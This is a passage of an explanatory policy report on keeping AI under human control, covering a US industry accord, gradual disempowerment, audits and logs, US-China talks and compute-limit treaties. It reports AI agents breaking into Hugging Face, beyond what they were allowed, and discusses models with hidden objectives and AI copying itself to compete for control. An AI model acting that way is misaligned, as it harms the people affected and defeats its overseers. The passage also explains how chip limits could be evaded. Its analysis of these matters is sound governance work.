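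On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 |
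| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates are an improvement, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company can meet every deadline with controls that don't work. Knight Capital, for example, had an account limit that failed to work. An independent board committee is also a weaker check in a company where one person controls the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director.

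Several members of the task force have interests that could conflict with oversight. Michael, who is building the system through which developers will report hacks and jailbreaks, works for a department that buys those developers' models. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies, which could prefer to use a way around a model's safeguards rather than have it fixed. America's National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret for its own use until someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw. Criminals then used the tool in the WannaCry attack of 2017.

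Ferguson's agency is investigating how OpenAI and Anthropic contain and disclose incidents. AI Central reports that the agency plans to compel testimony from both companies and from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. A subpoena could produce the evidence that METR had no power to demand. It could also make developers less willing to let outside investigators in, because a regulator might obtain what those investigators see.

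### The administration's case and its critics

Administration adviser David Sacks presented the accord as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. He has also argued that existing security laws would punish negligent companies, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. On this view, the government does not need to prescribe safety methods that may soon be out of date, because companies that fear a lawsuit will find good methods themselves. The accord also covers six large companies, while Congress has passed no comparable law. The accord's text allows that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law later.

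Critics answer that a lawsuit comes after the damage. The threat of one works well for ordinary accidents, because a large company can afford the damages and wants to avoid paying them. It works poorly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because the company can't lose more than it has. It also does nothing about harm a company causes lawfully or at the government's request.

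Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the idea of independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. That would address a weakness of the accord, under which the company chooses the auditor and receives the findings. It would also give the executive branch more information, so the agency would need some independence from the president.

AI Central has a more cynical explanation. It argues that the signatories already had all four layers, and that if Congress turns the accord into law, they will have written rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Ferguson has also described their safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors. The worry is reasonable, but lawmakers can address it by exempting small companies, as California did for most of the duties in SB 53. The worry also fits poorly with the complaint that the accord requires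 too little, because rules that cost nothing to follow would not keep competitors out.

The accord's largest gap is that all four layers apply only to companies. A government agency could therefore watch political opponents with a model that had passed every audit.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of their institutions without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI does more of the work people do now, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if every AI system does what its owner intends and elections continue.

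A strike shows how the mechanism works. Suppose a government gets part of its revenue from taxes on wages. Then

share of revenue lost = share that comes from wages × share of workers on strike

If taxes on wages provide 80% of a government's revenue and half the workforce strikes, the government loses 40% of its revenue until the strike ends. If machines do most of the work and taxes on wages provide only 10%, the same strike costs the government 5% of its revenue, so it can wait for the strike to end.

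The losses in different areas could reinforce one another. Companies that earn money from AI can spend some of it lobbying for rules that favour more automation, and AI-written news and entertainment can persuade voters to accept those rules. A country or company that keeps people involved in its decisions may fall behind one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this process could end in an existential catastrophe without any sudden leap in AI's abilities, and that preventing it would take international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

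Oil states are a natural comparison, since a government funded by oil can ignore its taxpayers. But Norway, which already had strong institutions when it found oil, has remained a democracy through half a century of oil wealth. This suggests that the outcome depends on the institutions a country has before its government stops needing its people.

Pensioners are another counterexample, because they do little paid work but have great political influence in most democracies through voting. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because pensioners live among working relatives who expect to retire, and there has not yet been a society in which almost nobody's work is needed. AI could also strengthen people's influence. A citizen with a capable AI adviser that serves their interests could follow a budget debate that only lobbyists understand today.

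*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, including this one. It points out that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. But if unemployment rises or a government stops listening, people who can still vote may react by taxing AI, restricting it or electing someone who will. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that each country has an incentive to let others slow down first. Whether voters will act in time is uncertain and probably depends on how fast the change comes.

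Laws written for incidents are poorly suited to this danger, because it involves no plotter to prosecute, no model to switch off, and no single event that a developer would have to report.

### Checks on the people in charge

Lawmakers could ban training a hidden loyalty into a model, but enforcing the ban would require auditors who can find one. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which four teams examined a model with a concealed goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Four teams are a small sample, and a determined insider would probably hide a loyalty better than the researchers did, but the result supports giving auditors full access. Illinois already lets auditors see the materials they reasonably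 need, so it could add a search for hidden loyalties to its yearly audit.

A log of privileged instructions would record every order that changes a model's behavior for all users, such as a new system prompt, and the name of the person who gave it. A simple way to make the log hard to falsify is to include in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. Anyone who alters an old entry must then recalculate every later code, and an outside body with a copy of the log can detect the change because the codes no longer match. Such a log would have shown who changed Grok in February and May 2025. The government could keep logs of military systems secret from the public and still let a judge or a congressional committee inspect them.

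Two people should have to approve any change that loosens a model's restrictions or gives someone new access. This would stop an employee acting alone, but not an owner who employs both approvers, so at least one approver should answer to someone other than the owner, as the members of OpenAI's safety committee answer to the foundation. One person should still be able to stop a model in an emergency. An official could misuse that power, but stopping a model is visible and a court can reverse it.

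All of these measures work better if insiders can report problems. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. California now protects a small group of staff who report dangers. Employees who work on classified projects need a separate route to an inspector or to Congress, because they could go to prison for talking to a newspaper.

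Only lawmakers and courts can restrain the government. Congress can refuse to fund AI systems that answer to one official, require a judge's approval before an agency uses AI to search citizens' records, and demand regular reports on secret uses. Courts can declare a use unlawful. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, and he gave them back the same day. To keep them, he would have needed people willing to defy the court with him, but a president with obedient AI systems might not need anyone else's cooperation.

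Checks inside the executive branch are easier to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct within government departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

A law could also keep people in the jobs where refusing an order matters most. It might require a human officer to carry out every arrest and a human official to sign every eviction, even after machines can do both more cheaply. Of these measures, only this one would also slow gradual disempowerment, because the state would still need people's cooperation. It would cost money every year, and its benefit would not be visible until people refused an order.

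## Agreements between states and the call to ban superintelligence

A national law applies only to developers and officials within its jurisdiction, and a rival may overtake a country that slows down to keep people in control. Governments have therefore sought common rules. They have endorsed human control many times but accepted very few binding duties.

### How states word the principle

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They listed "appropriate human oversight" among the issues to address, and warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories only affirm, recognise, resolve and encourage, so no government has to pass a law. They also did not specify whose intent a system should follow.

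Six months later, 25 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, called the progress since Bletchley inadequate, as SciTechDaily reported. They wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt development if worrying abilities appeared. They also proposed that some rules take effect automatically once AI reached a set level of capability. Governments would then not have to negotiate in an emergency, provided they could agree beforehand on how to measure capability.

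China's leader, Xi Jinping, announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It calls on developers to always keep AI under human control and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, a clear reference to American limits on chip exports.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, goes into more detail on loss of control. It does not rule out that AI could suddenly become much more capable, acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The framework makes preventing loss of control a principle and recommends that people keep the final decision and be able to cut a system off in an extreme case. It is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it. Neither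 Chinese text provides a way to restrain a government that controls AI.

The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, open to all member states, including the many that were not at the Bletchley summit. Kyler's opinion piece *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control* reports that at the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for human control as AI spreads in warfare and surveillance. But the Assembly had limited the dialogue to non-military uses, and the co-chairs only summarise the discussion, so states do not negotiate a binding text there.

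The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, binds the countries that ratify it. They must adopt oversight requirements suited to the risks and assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. However, they need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it sets no limit on how capable a model may become. The United States signed the convention in 2024 but will not be bound by it unless it ratifies. China took no part in the negotiations.

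### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, the two countries' presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

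Trump and Xi revived the talks at their May 2026 summit in Beijing. According to China's commerce ministry, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng then set up an AI dialogue and held its first session during trade talks in September (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

Both governments published their accounts after Xi's state visit a few days later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages, which are almost identical. The governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and establish a channel for incidents, but neither passage defines an incident. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House used Trump's term, "super intelligence", and claimed that Xi had agreed to it. The Chinese text kept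 the term "AI".

Bessent's examples of what he wants to discuss included agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). In November he added that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

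Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contains the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

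Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation. If one approval is enough, a general could sign an order and let software choose a thousand targets the same day.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November session took place. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

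By early December, the two governments had lead negotiators and a promised channel, but no published procedure or binding commitment. The dialogue also has to continue despite the dispute over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can evaluate models and act on what they find.

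### What an incident message needs to contain

Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Engineers in China would see an intruder using American servers, and their government would have to decide quickly whether this was an accident or an attack. A message reporting only "an AI incident" would not help them decide.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, drawn up after Chernobyl, binds both countries and is a good model. A state must report an accident that could spread radiation across borders, giving its time, place, nature and likely cause, and the protective measures taken. The table applies the same approach to the invented break-in.

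| Part of the message | Example | How it helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time and place | Since 01:10 UTC, at a power company in Jiangsu | Engineers know which records to search |
| Operator and intent | A private company's test agents; no agency ordered this | Officials have a reason to hold back from retaliating |
| Current state | 40 agents stopped, 15 still active | The power company can decide what to disconnect |
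| Identifying details | Network addresses and accounts the agents use | Engineers can block them at once |
| Next steps | Remaining agents stop at 05:00; please keep all records | China can check whether the promise comes true |
| Uncertainty | Cause unknown; next update at 06:00 | Nobody mistakes a guess for a finding |

A government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. The promise to stop at 05:00 helps because the recipient can check whether the sender keeps it, and a spy who keeps it gives up their access. The message should leave out the method of attack where possible, because describing it would show the other government how to break into similar systems.

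A communication channel between states also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test messages and a duty officer on each side would make the channel less dependent on the state of political relations.

The harder problem is that a government can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI took eight days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. The state reporting laws would then send the developer's report to state offices, which do not run the channel to Beijing. The United States would need a rule requiring such reports to reach the right federal official within hours.

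### A ban or a slower pace

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want the ban to remain until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in".

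The second condition also guards against an unaccountable controller, because the public could refuse a superintelligence that scientists had declared safe and controllable. But the text does not specify how many dissenting scientists would break a consensus, whether buy-in means a referendum, an opinion poll or a vote in parliament, or which country's public would have to agree.

More than 100,000 people signed the Statement, including two of the most cited AI researchers, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, former US national security adviser Susan Rice and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed the Statement as too vague to turn into policy. The criticism is fair for a text this short, although a call for a ban can come before the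 details, as it did with landmines.

Two appeals from 2026, the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" and the September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", call for slower development instead of a ban. In the essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes placing outside evaluators in companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He argues that this requires working with China, but also that China must not become the dominant AI power, which makes it harder to persuade China to slow down.

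Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while China's leadership and Chinese-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Both sides softened their tone within weeks.

A ban stops development until those who want it to resume have made their case, whereas a slower pace lets it continue and requires critics to show why it should slow further. If states let the computing power of the largest training run double each year instead of quadrupling, the largest run after three years would be 8 times today's size instead of 64 times. This would give safety researchers more time, but it might not be enough for them to finish their work.

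American politicians are divided too. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

### How inspectors could check a limit

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. It would also ban any later round of training above 10^23. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 before starting them. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility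 that inspectors monitor.

The time that a run takes is

training time = operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, of which a training run might use 40%. This gives the following times.

| H100 chips | 10^22 (must report) | 10^24 (banned above this) | 10^26 (California's threshold) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
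| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Counting chips is the natural place to start, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones and could register each chip before selling it. The register would miss chips that were smuggled or made in a secret factory. A cheat could also spread 960 chips over 60 sites, with 16 at each, and finish a run of 10^24 operations in a month if the chips worked together efficiently, although slow connections between the sites would delay them. The register must also record who uses each chip. Chinese organisations have been able to rent computing power in overseas data centres without buying restricted hardware, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

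Inspecting data centres can show what registered chips are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run and check that the results match the developer's records. They would still have to find the data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as a small city, so it would show up in satellite images and power companies' records, but a thousand chips use less than two megawatts and could be hidden in an ordinary factory.

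Inspectors can use reports on large training runs to learn what a developer intends before a run begins, but only if the developer reports honestly. Any fixed computing threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, then in four and a half years a run of 10^24 operations will match the performance that takes 10^26 today.

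MIRI's draft therefore allows the thresholds to be lowered later and restricts research into more efficient training. That restriction is the hardest part to verify, because researchers can develop ideas without a data centre. It would also let officials decide which ideas computer scientists may pursue.

A limit on training does not stop the use of existing models. A treaty imposing such a limit just before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would not have stopped them, because their models had already been trained.

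### Would a ban be safe and fair?

Opponents of a ban fear that honest countries would stop while others cheated. The Soviet Union set a serious precedent when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which had no inspections, and then built a huge secret weapons programme. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who supports restraint, concedes in a Mail & Guardian opinion piece that major powers fear caution will let rivals pull ahead.

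Supporters can point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's sites. Large training runs are currently more like missiles than biological weapons, because they need equipment that is hard to hide. Someone secretly using 1,000 chips would need eight years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, so inspectors could miss many small sites without disaster. But this advantage shrinks as better training methods reduce the number of operations needed.

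A country could also break the treaty openly. It could keep 100,000 chips in a registered data centre, expel the inspectors and finish the same training run in a month. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. Other states would have far less time to respond if a country abandoned an AI treaty, unless that treaty also limited how many chips each country could keep.

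Another objection is that if more capable AI would find cures sooner, delaying it would let people die who could have been saved. The strength of this objection depends on how the ban is written. The Statement would allow any AI short of superintelligence, whereas MIRI's limit would have prohibited GPT-4, which by Epoch AI's estimate took about 20 times as many operations to train as the limit allows. Some valuable scientific systems would still be permitted. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned its developers a Nobel Prize, was trained with less computing power than even the draft's lower threshold for reporting. But a ban at MIRI's level would still mean giving up large benefits, and its supporters have to argue that the danger justifies this.

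The objection most relevant to human control is that the enforcing body could itself become an unaccountable controller. It would know where all powerful chips are and could decide who may use them. If members have credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence, MIRI's draft treaty lets them sabotage or bomb its data centres, even if that country never joined and its people had no vote on the treaty.

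Treaty drafters could reduce this danger by separating the powers. The body could inspect models but not build them, publish its findings, and leave any penalty to a different institution whose decisions could be appealed to a court. The International Atomic Energy Agency works partly this way, since it inspects nuclear sites and can refer violations to the UN Security Council. But the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, each have a veto there and could block any penalty against themselves.

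Both governments might also demand an exemption for their armed forces. Companies would then have to stop, while each government could continue in its most secret programmes. Inspectors can work on military sites if states let them. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Those inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume before the treaty expired in 2026.
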